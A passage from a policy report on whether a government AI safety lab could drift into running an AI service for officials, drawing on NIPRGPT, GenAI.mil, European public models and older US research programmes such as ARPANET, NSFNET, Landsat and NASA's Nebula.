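Woodward and Rogoyski, writing two months after the ban, also think building a frontier model in Britain is impossible. They would rather run foreign frontier models on British soil and have governments, not companies, negotiate guarantees of access. They argue that a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than a pound spent on training an advanced model. The attacks documented so far have mostly used old weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords.

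Running a foreign model locally would solve only part of the problem. Washington could not switch off a copy in a British data centre, but it could make using it illegal under American law. The licence requirement that Lutnick lifted on 30 June had covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Under such a requirement, an American company might have to stop updating the model or tell its British customer to stop using it. A treaty would help more than local hosting, provided that Washington kept to it.

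Open models are the cheapest fallback, and they look quite good, since AISI found that they trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks. During the ban, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders pointed out in an open letter that Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model, remained freely available and was only a little behind Anthropic's. Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to prepare open models for valuable infrastructure, ensure that critical public systems can switch between suppliers, and control enough computing to keep essential work going. They suggest that AISI work on biosecurity and check whether countries are keeping to an agreed slowdown in AI, but they do not suggest that it run the fallback.

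Many of the best open models are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If it asked allies to do the same and they agreed, the US government would control Britain's access to both its main supply of models and its fallback. The remaining alternatives would be French and other Western open models, and home-built ones such as Lumen if they turn out well. Such a restriction would also make a safety lab's model more valuable, though probably not enough to justify training one for this purpose alone.

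On balance, the case against a state-built frontier model is stronger than the case for one, as long as Britain can use older American models and open ones. Most public services don't need the newest system and could fall back on one a few months behind. Cyber defence is the main exception, because attackers may have newer models. But if a lab trained a model for research anyway, the state would already have paid the large cost that critics object to, and ministers would have little reason from that argument not to use the model.

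### When the pressure would reach the safety lab

In Britain the fund, Cosine and the government's own digital teams now handle most of the demand for sovereign AI. Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, reports that the council, which advises the prime minister, warned in October that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer". Even so, nobody has publicly asked AISI to supply a domestic alternative.

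This would change most if the safety lab owned the only capable model under the state's control. Suppose a lab had trained one for research, Washington then imposed a ban that covered every recent American model, and Lumen was late or not good enough. Practical need would be reason enough for ministers to ask for the lab's model. If the lab refused, hospitals and network defenders would have to manage without a working tool, and few lab directors would hold out for long. Agreeing might even be the right decision. The risk of drift would come mostly after the ban, when the foreign models came back and some of the emergency users preferred to keep using the lab's.

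A lab that had never trained a model could still be drawn into deployment because of its staff's skills. AISI's researchers regularly run open models to test them, and few people in government know how to do that at scale. During a long ban, the quickest response might be to put an open model on a public supercomputer, give departments accounts, and lend AISI's engineers to keep it running. AISI's staff would then be running a service, even though the model was not AISI's own. This pressure is weaker than it would be if AISI owned the model, because the government's digital teams or a hosting company could do the same work with a few weeks' notice.

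A lab could lose computing power even if it never deploys a model. AISI has priority on public machines that the government also wants for other purposes. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) describes computing power as essential to science, industrial competitiveness and sovereign capability, and Cosine is already training its model on one of the public supercomputers. In an emergency, ministers could give the lab's share to whoever ran the fallback service. The lab might then volunteer to run the service itself to gain some say over when it got its chips back.

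CAISI faces a different form of this pressure, because American export controls cannot cut off the American government. Federal agencies can still lose access to a model when officials quarrel with the company that makes it. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. A department that wanted to avoid a company's conditions might well prefer a government-built model, but it would be much more likely to turn to a defence contractor or another AI company than to CAISI.

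The present arrangement protects AISI only while the other suppliers deliver. If Cosine launches a good model in early 2027 and departments buy it, ministers will have an alternative to AISI in the next ban. If Lumen fails, or if Cosine runs out of money or is sold to a foreign buyer, the government will need another supplier. The sovereignty plan that the Council for Science and Technology wants would be a good place to name a fallback operator with its own engineers and chips. Otherwise ministers will have to find one during a ban, when a lab with a working model would be the easiest choice.

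## What happened when public research teams gave language models to officials?

Neither AISI nor CAISI has its own model to offer officials, but several other public research bodies have given them one. The largest case is NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) released in June 2024. More than 700,000 people had used it by the time the Air Force closed it eighteen months later. AFRL is a military technology lab, not a safety lab, but it gave a language model to people doing ordinary work, told them the arrangement was temporary, and then had to deal with the demand.

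### An experiment almost anyone could join

The chatbot got its name from NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified work. The Air Force Research Laboratory's information directorate in Rome, New York, built it as part of a software platform called Dark Saber. The lab and the Air Force's chief information officer launched it as an "experimental bridge" for staff to use while commercial products went through military security checks. In its launch statement, the lab invited airmen, guardians (members of the Space Force), civilian staff and contractors with a military identity card to register, at no cost to them or their units. The chatbot answered questions, drafted letters and background papers, and wrote code.

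AFRL's research questions were how much computing the chatbot needed, how well it met security rules and what problems came up in practice. It also wanted users' feedback to help the Air Force write policy and negotiate with companies. These are questions about running and buying a service, and the lab could answer them only by letting ordinary staff use one. So NIPRGPT was an openly announced deployment from its first day. A safety lab that studies how people use AI at work, as one of CAISI's teams does, could quite easily justify thousands of users as part of its research, while a lab that studies deceptive models would struggle to.

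The Air Force also had a practical motive. As ChatGPT and Gemini spread, its leaders feared that troops would paste sensitive information into unapproved tools, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. An approved chatbot would give troops a safer place to use that information.

AFRL used customised versions of publicly available models for NIPRGPT instead of training its own. It never disclosed which ones, though they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that an Air Force spokesperson later described NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools that industry had put together with the lab's help. AFRL therefore had much less invested in its chatbot than a safety lab would have in a frontier model it had trained itself.

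The total cost of NIPRGPT is unclear. The best public figure covers only one supplier, Arize AI, which won a 12-month research contract worth about $1.2 million to improve the system's engineering, according to Intelligence Community News' *Arize AI earns AFWERX direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract*. That figure excludes the computing, the models and AFRL's own staff. AFRL also disclosed little about related work. When 404 Media requested documents on a December 2023 generative AI contract with another company, Ask Sage, AFRL sent back page after page of redactions, as 404 Media reported in *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*. Outsiders trying to work out whether a safety lab is doing research or running a service could easily run into the same problem.

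### From 80,000 users to 700,000

More than 80,000 airmen and guardians tried NIPRGPT in its first three months. Alexis Bonnell, AFRL's chief information officer, took this as proof of demand but was more interested in how people used it. Most had connected it to their own documents, so that it looked up relevant passages before answering. Military Times' *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* (2024) also reports that Bonnell hoped the usage data would strengthen the Air Force's position when it bought a commercial product.

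By November 2024, some users were asking for better features and others for a separate copy of NIPRGPT for their own unit, which was more than the lab wanted to provide. Amanda Bullock, who led AFRL's work on AI, said in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot* that staff told these users that what they needed already existed and they could buy it from a small company. Bullock called NIPRGPT "at its heart, a research experiment" and hoped that commercial tools would vastly surpass it. At the same conference, Bonnell said that full deployment was not the goal, MeriTalk reported.

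This looks much more like Wilson's account of public managers than Niskanen's. A lab that wanted the largest possible budget would have welcomed requests for more features and more copies, but AFRL sent the customers elsewhere. It may have had little choice. Bullock said the lab's supercomputers and its commercial suppliers were both short of the right computing power, and Congress had not planned for a technology that arrived so fast. But such a lab would have used the shortage as a reason to ask for money, and Bullock mostly talked about moving people to other products.

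The number of users still kept growing. NIPRGPT was meant for the Air Force and Space Force at launch, but people in the other services could use it too, and the total of 700,000 covers the whole Defense Department. A Space Force squadron commander said it had "helped tremendously in mission planning" and with writing appraisals and award citations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes More Uses for AI*.

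By July 2025 the official description had changed as well. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) calls the chatbot a capability the department offers and never mentions an experiment. It says users may use NIPRGPT "for operational purposes" because it had an authority to operate, the formal security approval that American government systems need. Users could enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, though not personal data or export-controlled material. The FAQ also mentions a technical support and operations team, continuous monitoring and a feedback address, which is roughly what a permanent service would have had.

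### The Army's objection

The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, a month before it opened its own tool, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, explained the decision that summer in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). Garciga thought NIPRGPT had been good for training people but was not comfortable with its security, especially when it handled personal information and, in a few cases, sensitive contract data. Garciga also saw no reason for the government to spend taxpayers' money rebuilding what banks, hospitals and drug companies could already buy.

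The Air Force's FAQ, published at about the same time, reads like a reply. It lists independent security assessments and extensive attacks by a certified Pentagon red team (people who test a system by trying to break into it). It also bans personal data, which was one of Garciga's concerns. It is hard to say who was right without access to the assessments. The Army was also a competitor, since it had the Workspace and had also developed a chatbot called CamoGPT. The Pentagon's AI office later endorsed the Workspace for joint headquarters around the world.

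Gabriel Chiulli, a technology chief at the Army's cloud agency, gave a more relevant reason. He said the Army was moving from trying AI to relying on it, and wanted rules for AI "used in a production state", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. An experiment can have looser arrangements for records, support and personal data. But if hundreds of thousands of people come to depend on a safety lab's pilot, the lab should expect other departments to judge the pilot as a service, whatever the lab calls it.

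Some AI companies also objected, arguing that the Air Force was wasting time and money on its own system when it could use theirs. A safety lab would be more vulnerable to this complaint than AFRL, because the lab needs the same companies to let it test their models.

### Three weeks' notice

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the whole department access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT in 2026, but it told staff that the tool would close on 31 December, when the current contract ended, which gave them three weeks to move.

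Users would lose their chat histories and workspaces when the system shut down, and their files would not transfer automatically to GenAI.mil. The Air Force told them to copy anything important into official archives but gave them no tool for exporting it. It also admitted that GenAI.mil might not meet every need and promised to look for gaps.

Hundreds of thousands of people had used NIPRGPT, some of them for mission planning, but the Air Force still shut it down early and made poor arrangements for their data. The service's popularity with officials did not protect it once a stronger, approved replacement was available, though it might have if closing the service had left them without an alternative.

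### Which parts were drift?

The chief information officer announced NIPRGPT openly and the lab said what it was for, so the launch itself was not drift. AFRL also planned to close the tool, and its officials said publicly that it would not last and encouraged users to go elsewhere. An Air Force spokesperson says that data from NIPRGPT shaped the requirements and safeguards for later systems. The spokesperson has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits what the lab promised at the start.

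The period in between looks more like mission creep. A tool for two services spread to the others. Officials had called it a research experiment in November 2024, but by July 2025 it was a capability for operational use. Nobody seems to have announced a change of purpose. The security approval may be older than the FAQ, so the shift could have been earlier and more gradual than these two dates suggest.

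Calling NIPRGPT a "bridge" made this easier. An experiment normally ends when researchers have their answer, whereas a bridge has to stay in service until its replacement is ready. If the commercial products had taken five more years to pass the security checks, AFRL could have kept running NIPRGPT throughout without breaking its word. The case therefore doesn't show that the lab would have stopped without a replacement. A new platform and an expiring contract, both outside the lab's control, determined the shutdown date.

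A safety lab would find it harder to give up a model it had trained itself. When AFRL's service closed, AFRL lost an interface and some supporting software, and its researchers could keep using the same commercial models. A safety lab that closed its service would still have the model, the computing power and the people who knew how to run it, so it could always restart fairly easily.

### GenAI.mil after the handover

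The replacement, GenAI.mil, grew faster, passing one million users by February 2026, two months after launch. Later figures are hard to compare because officials counted in different ways. In June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users. In July, Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the total at almost 1.7 million. In September, James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The June figure was therefore probably a count of everyone who had tried the platform. The same week Mazol spoke, the Pentagon's top AI officer said it had had more than two million users in one week,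 according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, so Mazol may have been using the July total.

| Date | Service | Users reported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | NIPRGPT | Over 80,000 since June |
| December 2025 | NIPRGPT | Over 700,000 since launch |
| February 2026 | GenAI.mil | Over 1 million |
| June 2026 | GenAI.mil | 1.5 million |
| July 2026 | GenAI.mil | Almost 1.7 million |
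| September 2026 | GenAI.mil | 1.7 million, about 500,000 of them heavy users; over 2 million in one week by another count |

Mazol compared GenAI.mil's success with the roughly 80,000 people who were using generative AI through "homebrew, bespoke models" from AFRL and elsewhere when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. That comparison overstates GenAI.mil's growth, because NIPRGPT alone had passed 80,000 users by September 2024 and reached 700,000 before GenAI.mil replaced it. Even against 700,000, GenAI.mil more than doubled the number of people using AI within seven months. Clearer orders to use it and a better-known product both contributed to the increase.

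Mazol also said that the Pentagon would put commercial frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Classified work had looked like the best niche for a public model because companies seemed unable to do it. If companies supply that too, a safety lab has little to offer officials that they can't get elsewhere.

### A chat service inside the European Commission

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, is more like a safety lab than AFRL is. It hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which since 2023 has helped the Commission check whether the largest online platforms and search engines are controlling the risks from their algorithms.

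The JRC also built GPT@JRC, a chat service for its staff. Like the Air Force, it wanted people to use language models without sending confidential text to public chatbots. Staff could choose between open models on the JRC's own machines and commercial models under contract. This fits the stage described earlier in which a lab uses AI for its own office work.

Staff elsewhere in the Commission wanted something similar, and in October 2024 its central IT department launched GPT@EC for them. The research body had shown that the idea worked, and the IT department, whose normal job is running computer systems, provided the service to the larger audience. This is close to what Dunleavy would expect of senior researchers, who like to start interesting projects and leave routine services to others.

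Running a chat service probably both helped and hindered the JRC's research. Engineers who keep the service running have less time for other work, but scientists got a tool they could use on confidential documents, and JRC staff published a study of the first year's use. Studying how its own experts use AI is reasonably close to the JRC's job, since it advises on policy across many fields. Such a study would be further from the job of a lab that exists to study dangerous capabilities.

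### Two publicly funded models

AFRL and the JRC mostly supplied models that others had built. Public research bodies in Poland and Switzerland built their own, though neither model was at the frontier.

PLLuM is a family of Polish-language models. A group of universities and research institutes, led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology, made the first versions with about 14.5 million zlotys from Poland's digital affairs ministry and released them in February 2025. They took open models from companies such as Meta and Mistral and trained them further on Polish text, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. Anyone could try a public chat version from the start.

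The researchers had scientific aims, but the ministry was paying for something that Polish offices could use. When the models were released, it was already planning an assistant for mObywatel, the state's app for identity documents and public services. A second consortium then took over adapting PLLuM for public administration. NASK, a state research institute, leads it, and its members include the ministry's own IT centre, which runs mObywatel. PLLuM's move from research to public service was clearly by design, because the ministry wanted a service when it funded the research and brought in an operator when the models were ready.

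Switzerland's Apertus began more as a research project. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it from scratch with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, mostly with public money, and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. The team published the weights, the training methods and detailed documentation of the data so that scientists and firms could fully inspect the model and build on it.

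The universities deployed Apertus to everyone by publishing its weights, and let other organisations deal with the users. Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecoms company, offered the model to business customers, and Public AI, a non-profit project, put it on a public chat site, so the universities did not need to run a help desk. A safety lab could copy this only if its model was harmless enough to publish. If the model was dangerous, the lab would have to keep the weights private, and anyone who wanted to use the model would have to come to the lab.

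### What officials were asking for

In the American case, and probably in Brussels too, much of the demand came from people who already had a chatbot at home and wanted one at work. If employers refuse, staff may use one anyway without telling them. In a Thomson Reuters survey from the summer of 2026, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. By then, American agencies had had almost free access to approved tools for a year.

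Demand is more urgent when data is confidential, because officials can't get much help with a draft contract if they can't paste it into a public chatbot. Cost matters too. NIPRGPT was free to the units that used it, so they didn't have to bid for a budget.

But officials wanted any capable tool that their security staff would allow and somebody else would pay for, not a laboratory's model in particular. In 2024 the quickest way to get one in the Air Force was through a research lab, because the lab could start its experiment while companies were still going through security checks. By December 2025 Google had a product that met the same needs, and the lab no longer had an advantage.

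### What governments can buy instead

The US General Services Administration (GSA) has made commercial AI so cheap for federal agencies, through a purchasing programme called OneGov, that no public lab could undercut the prices. GSA (2025) announced in August that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each. Google charged 47 cents per agency for a year of Gemini, and GSA got Grok from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for 42 cents.

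Those offers were introductory, and some have now been replaced by more ordinary terms. Under GSA's new agreement with OpenAI, which runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026, agencies pay half price for what they use, with no minimum order. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the agreement also waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and state, local and tribal governments can get the same terms. For an agency with 10,000 staff, the waiver saves $1.8 million a year in licence fees, leaving only usage to pay for.

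The other companies have been extending their offers for short periods. Anthropic extended its $1 deal for Claude, which was due to end in September 2026, by one month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Google extended its Gemini deal again after the 47-cent offer ran out on 15 November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

Britain has no offer quite like these. Its departments pay for each licence of Microsoft's Copilot under a five-year government agreement with the company that began in November 2024. In a trial that autumn, 20,000 officials used Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The business department's separate evaluation did not find good evidence that such savings made its staff more productive. Because British departments pay for every licence, they would save more by switching to a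 lab's free model than American agencies that pay no licence fee. Cheap commercial AI therefore probably does less to keep a British lab from drifting into deployment.

Even national laboratories with supercomputers buy from companies. OpenAI lists Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories that looked for new work in the 1990s, among its users, and reports that ChatGPT cut months of work on an early fusion-research model to hours. OpenAI is describing its own product, so it may overstate the time saved. But if Livermore's scientists find a commercial chatbot worth using, a tax office probably doesn't need one built by a safety lab.

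Low prices may not last. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement expert at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 research paper that the real costs of the OneGov deals come later, once agencies depend on a product and have lost bargaining power, according to FedScoop. If prices rise steeply in 2029, when OpenAI's discount will have ended, a finance ministry might reconsider a model the state already owns. By then, though, officials would be used to ChatGPT or Gemini, which would help the companies raise prices and also make officials reluctant to switch to a lab's less polished tool.

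Users can also lose a supplier for political reasons, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did during the June export order. The Pentagon had planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil before it blacklisted Anthropic, which had ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or with lethal autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting illegal in August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

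The Pentagon responded by adding ChatGPT and Grok to the platform alongside Gemini on 31 August. An official said the department wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor. The department did not ask AFRL to bring back NIPRGPT. A country with several willing suppliers has little need for a public model to fall back on, and the United States has more such suppliers than any other country. Britain relies mostly on American suppliers, so its access is less secure.

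Computing capacity could become a tighter limit than price. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that neither the department nor industry had the capacity for AI in everything. A shortage would make a safety lab's chips attractive to other departments. It would also make the lab less willing to share them, since its researchers couldn't use the chips being used to answer officials' questions.

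In all four cases in the table below, someone other than the original research team came to serve most of the users, or was preparing to. Only NIPRGPT ended because of strong commercial products. In the other three cases, an IT department, a second consortium or a private company was ready to take over the work. A safety lab without such a partner would be more likely to run the service itself.

| Case | Purpose at the start | Model | Route to users | Outcome |
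|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT, United States | Test demand, computing needs and security before buying commercial tools | Customised versions of existing models | The lab opened it to Air Force and Space Force staff, and use spread to other services | The Air Force closed it in December 2025 and sent users to GenAI.mil |
| GPT@JRC, European Commission | Give the centre's own staff safe access to AI | Open and commercial models | An internal tool for a research body | The Commission's IT department launched GPT@EC for other staff in 2024 |
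| PLLuM, Poland | Build Polish-language models, with public offices in mind | Open models with further training on Polish | A public chat version, with an assistant planned for the state's app | A second consortium, including the app's operator, took on adaptation for offices |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Build a fully open model for research and industry | Trained from scratch by public universities | Published weights | Swisscom and Public AI offered it to users |

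## Which state research programmes became services, and which handed the work over?

The chatbots that public research teams gave to officials are only a few years old, but older American programmes show what happens over time when outsiders come to rely on something a research agency built. These programmes include two computer networks, the Landsat satellites and Nebula, a NASA computing service. In each case the agency eventually stopped running the service, but the reasons differed and some of the transfers went badly.

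### ARPANET

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started ARPANET in 1969 to connect computers at universities and contractors. It was an experiment in packet switching, which splits messages into small blocks, sends them separately and reassembles them at the receiving machine. ARPA expected researchers to use the network to share expensive computers, but by 1973 an ARPA study found that email made up about three-quarters of the traffic.

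ARPA did not want to run an everyday communications service. In the early 1970s it offered the ARPANET to AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, but AT&T declined. On 1 July 1975 ARPA transferred the network to the Defense Communications Agency, which already ran long-distance communications for the military.

The new operator, the Defense Communications Agency, treated ARPANET as a finished service. Its *ARPANET Management Transition* (1975) set a charge of $4,900 a month for each switching node, plus 1% for overheads, or about $59,000 a year per node. With 57 nodes that summer, the network cost its sponsors roughly $3.4 million a year. ARPA became a customer and was billed for the nodes it sponsored. The operator allowed only official government business and did not want to compete with companies. A contractor could join only if a government sponsor showed that no adequate commercial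 service existed.

Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that built the network's switches, called the transfer a success in its official history. The company was hardly neutral, since it kept the contract to run the network's control centre. But keeping the same contractor probably helped, because the same engineers looked after the same machines for a new customer.

Researchers did lose some time. In 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, paid $4 million to connect 40 more universities and colleges to ARPANET. The work took until 1990, a delay that Steve Wolff, who later ran NSF's networking division, blamed on the defence agency's bureaucracy. By then NSF had built a faster network of its own. Engineers installed and removed some of the ARPANET nodes in the same week, according to *NSFNET*, the final report on NSF's network.

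The military and the researchers also wanted different things from a network. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network, MILNET, and left ARPANET to the researchers. A safety lab could avoid this problem quite easily by giving one copy of its model to an operator and keeping another for experiments.

### NSFNET and its acceptable use policy

NSF started its network, NSFNET, in the mid-1980s to connect scientists to six supercomputer centres. By mid-1987 it was overloaded. NSF hired Merit Network, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The backbone, the long-distance lines that joined regional networks, opened in July 1988, and traffic doubled within a month. The number of connected networks rose from 217 to more than 50,000 by April 1995.

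The NSFNET backbone cost NSF $57.9 million over seven and a half years, or about $7.7 million a year. Michigan added $5 million, and IBM and MCI contributed far more staff and equipment than their agreements required because they wanted to learn a business they expected to grow. A safety lab might find similar partners for a model, but AI companies already know how to run one, so they would have less to learn.

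NSF's acceptable use policy limited what people could send over the backbone. Until mid-1990, a draft policy required traffic to support scientific research and other scholarly activities. NSF then widened this to research and education, according to *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, a post on an Internet history mailing list. The June 1992 version, reproduced in Living Internet's *Usenet Newsgroups Security*, allowed open research and education at American institutions. It also let companies' research arms take part in open scholarly work.

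The policy allowed or barred traffic according to its purpose. A drug company's scientists could discuss a published paper with a university but could not use the backbone to take orders. Foreign researchers could use the backbone to communicate with Americans if their own networks gave American researchers the same access. Companies could announce products for research or teaching, but not advertise them.

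The policy applied only to the backbone. The regional networks that connected universities to it could set their own rules, so a regional network could legally sign up a bank. But the bank's business traffic needed another route across the country.

NSF could not practically check the purpose of each message, so it relied on the connected networks and their users. *What has NSF done to follow congressional AUP mandate?* (Cook, 1993) quotes a mailing-list reader who wanted to scrap the policy because, in the reader's view, very few people obeyed it. Nobody seems to have measured compliance. Wolff replied that the policy should go when it no longer applied to anything, or when NSF could properly spend its research and education money on other purposes. A safety lab could enforce a research-only rule more strictly because it can log what people ask a model, but its staff would then be reading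 officials' drafts.

Much of the pressure on the policy came from the regional networks, and NSF had helped to cause it by giving grants that were too small to build them. Jane Caviness, who managed the NSFNET programme, told the networks' managers to find the rest of the money however they could, and companies were an obvious source. Ellen Hoffman, a manager at Merit, gave the example of Ford wanting to join a network that already served 30 Michigan universities and colleges. The network could build a second system for Ford or let Ford share the existing one.

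Partly because of the cost of a much faster backbone, Merit, IBM and MCI announced in September 1990 that a new non-profit company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), would run the backbone as Merit's subcontractor. ANS would also sell connections to businesses and use the income to support the academic network. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 1991.

Commercial providers, including Performance Systems International, complained that NSF was competing with them unfairly. Universities worried about the price and quality of their connections. Members of Congress questioned the partners at hearings, and NSF's inspector general looked into the arrangement. In 1992 Congress changed the law to let NSF support networks that were also used substantially for other purposes, if those uses made the networks better for research and education.

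Wolff wanted commercial use to grow. He thought it "had to come" because otherwise businesses would build separate networks and universities would be left on the margin. More customers would also lower the price for everyone. NSF favoured wider use but did not want to be the provider. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) explains that NSF designed the next arrangement partly so that it could stop operating a network and return to supporting advanced research.

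### Closing the NSFNET backbone

To close its backbone, NSF paid in 1994 for exchange points where commercial networks could pass traffic to each other, and helped the regional networks pay for new connections. The regional networks were supposed to leave the backbone by 31 October 1994, but all of them missed the date, one by a day and others by up to four months. Their new suppliers were often late, and some networks were reluctant to leave a service that worked.

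In January 1995 Merit began to send 60-day notices that it could not withdraw. By mid-April only seven regional networks had fully disconnected from the backbone. Merit then announced that it would disconnect everyone on 21 April, nine days before the final shutdown, to find out who still depended on the backbone. Several operators replied that they would lose their Internet connection completely, and Merit made separate arrangements for them. The backbone closed on 30 April with little trouble.

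Priscilla Huston, then the programme's manager, explained in NSF's announcement (reproduced by Tech Insider) that people could now buy ordinary network services commercially. NSF kept a smaller, faster network for its supercomputer centres.

The acceptable use policy probably made the closure easier. It kept most business traffic off NSF's subsidised backbone, which gave companies a reason to pay for other networks, and some of those networks later took over the universities' traffic. The rule did not hold forever, but it gave other suppliers time to appear. A research-only rule at a safety lab could have the same benefit, as long as officials who need an AI tool have money to buy one elsewhere.

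### Landsat

NASA launched the first Landsat, originally called the Earth Resources Technology Satellite, in July 1972 as an experiment in studying land from orbit. The Interior Department had pressed for such a satellite and in 1966 had announced plans for its own. NASA preferred developing new satellites to supplying images indefinitely, and it also had to pay for the Space Shuttle. The White House budget office did not want to commit to a permanent system until someone had shown that it was worth the cost.

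People began to rely on the images anyway. The US Geological Survey, part of the Interior Department, sold them from a data centre in South Dakota. Oil companies used them to look for promising rock formations, and Canada, Brazil and Italy built their own receiving stations. In 1977 NASA, the Agriculture Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather agency, jointly used Landsat to estimate the Soviet wheat harvest to within about 1% of the official figure. NASA had launched three Landsats by 1978, but the programme was still officially experimental.

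Interior's data centre dealt with most customers, which spared NASA much of the routine work. NASA still had to pay for each new satellite, even though the departments that benefited most had their own budgets.

President Jimmy Carter assigned Landsat to NOAA in 1979 and wanted private companies to run it eventually. NOAA took over in 1983. It knew how to operate satellites, but it was a poor match because it worked mainly on weather and oceans and had much less use for pictures of land than the Interior or Agriculture departments did. By then, President Ronald Reagan's administration had cut the money for later Landsats and wanted a private operator much sooner than Carter had planned.

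Congress agreed to commercialise the Landsat satellites in the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984. The next year EOSAT, a joint venture of Hughes and RCA, took over their marketing and operation. It charged up to about $4,400 for a detailed image and restricted copying, and many university researchers could not afford the images they needed. Sales were far too low to pay for new satellites, and the government was slow to provide the subsidies it had promised. In 1989 NOAA ran out of operating money and told EOSAT to prepare to switch off both working satellites, but the White House and Congress found emergency funds.

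The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 returned Landsat to government. Congress found that the cost of the images had held back science and that full commercialisation was not possible in the foreseeable future. The first plan was for NASA and the Defense Department to run the programme jointly, but Defense soon withdrew. EOSAT's replacement satellite, Landsat 6, failed to reach orbit in 1993.

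Since the launch of Landsat 7 in 1999, NASA has built the satellites and the Geological Survey has taken over running them. The Survey had been serving Landsat's users since the 1970s, so it knew what they wanted. In 2008 it made the images free. Within a year people had downloaded about a million, compared with about 25,000 sold in the best year.

Landsat shows that a lab can't assume a company will take over whatever it no longer wants to run. Much of the demand for Landsat images came from governments and scientists, who did valuable work but had little to spend on images. A safety lab might have similar trouble handing over its model if officials liked it mainly because it was free.

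### Nebula

Nebula grew out of a plan to tidy up NASA's websites. In 2008 a team at Ames, a NASA research centre in California, was working on a standard way for developers to build and host them. According to NASA Spinoff's *Web Solutions Inspire Cloud Computing Software* (2012), the team realised that it first needed a general supply of computing power, so it built a cloud, a pool of machines from which users can draw as much computing as they need over a network. Few commercial clouds were available then, and the team thought many other organisations would find its software useful.

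Unlike ARPA, the managers of NASA's Ames research centre wanted more users for Nebula, their cloud platform. Chris Kemp, the centre's chief information officer, promoted it as a host for other parts of NASA, according to Nextgov's *NASA could outsource flights, insource IT* (2009). Vivek Kundra, the federal government's chief information officer, wanted it for work outside NASA too, and InformationWeek's *NASA Evaluates Nebula Cloud Platform* reported that NASA was discussing wider federal use with him.

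The need for money also influenced what work Nebula took on. Williams (2012), a later chief information officer at Ames, explains in the presentation *NASA's Nebula Cloud Computing Initiative* that the 2009 budget had no line for a cloud because someone would have had to request it in 2007. Kundra offered funding if Nebula would host a new version of USAspending.gov, the public website on federal spending. The team accepted. The deal paid some of its bills and gave it political protection, but annoyed its developers. The team then took money from Microsoft to process images of Mars.

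The Ames case is about the clearest in the American record of a funding gap leading a technical team to serve outsiders. But Ames's computing office led the effort, so the case is weaker evidence about scientists whose main interest is research. A safety lab's computing staff could still act similarly if they had spare machines and no budget for next year.

By early 2012 Nebula had more than 400 accounts across NASA. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Progress in Adopting Cloud-Computing Technologies* (2013) counts 73 NASA projects that used it, mostly as tests, and puts the total investment at $19.7 million. Nebula's machines sat in a shipping container with room for about 15,000 processors, while a large commercial data centre of the time had up to 376,000 processor cores. NASA told Rackspace, a hosting company, that eight developers had written the software, some of them part-time.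 Rackspace had assumed there were 400 and had asked to meet them.

### The test against Amazon and Microsoft

NASA's science directorate, a possible long-term customer, leased Nebula from July to November 2011 to see whether it was good enough. *Nebula Testing Initiative* (Little, 2012) describes how testers first ran standard programs, including one that solves a large set of equations and the codes NASA uses to allocate supercomputer time. They then asked science teams to try their own work on Nebula, such as weather forecasting and processing telescope images. The testers also compared Nebula with clouds from Amazon and Microsoft.

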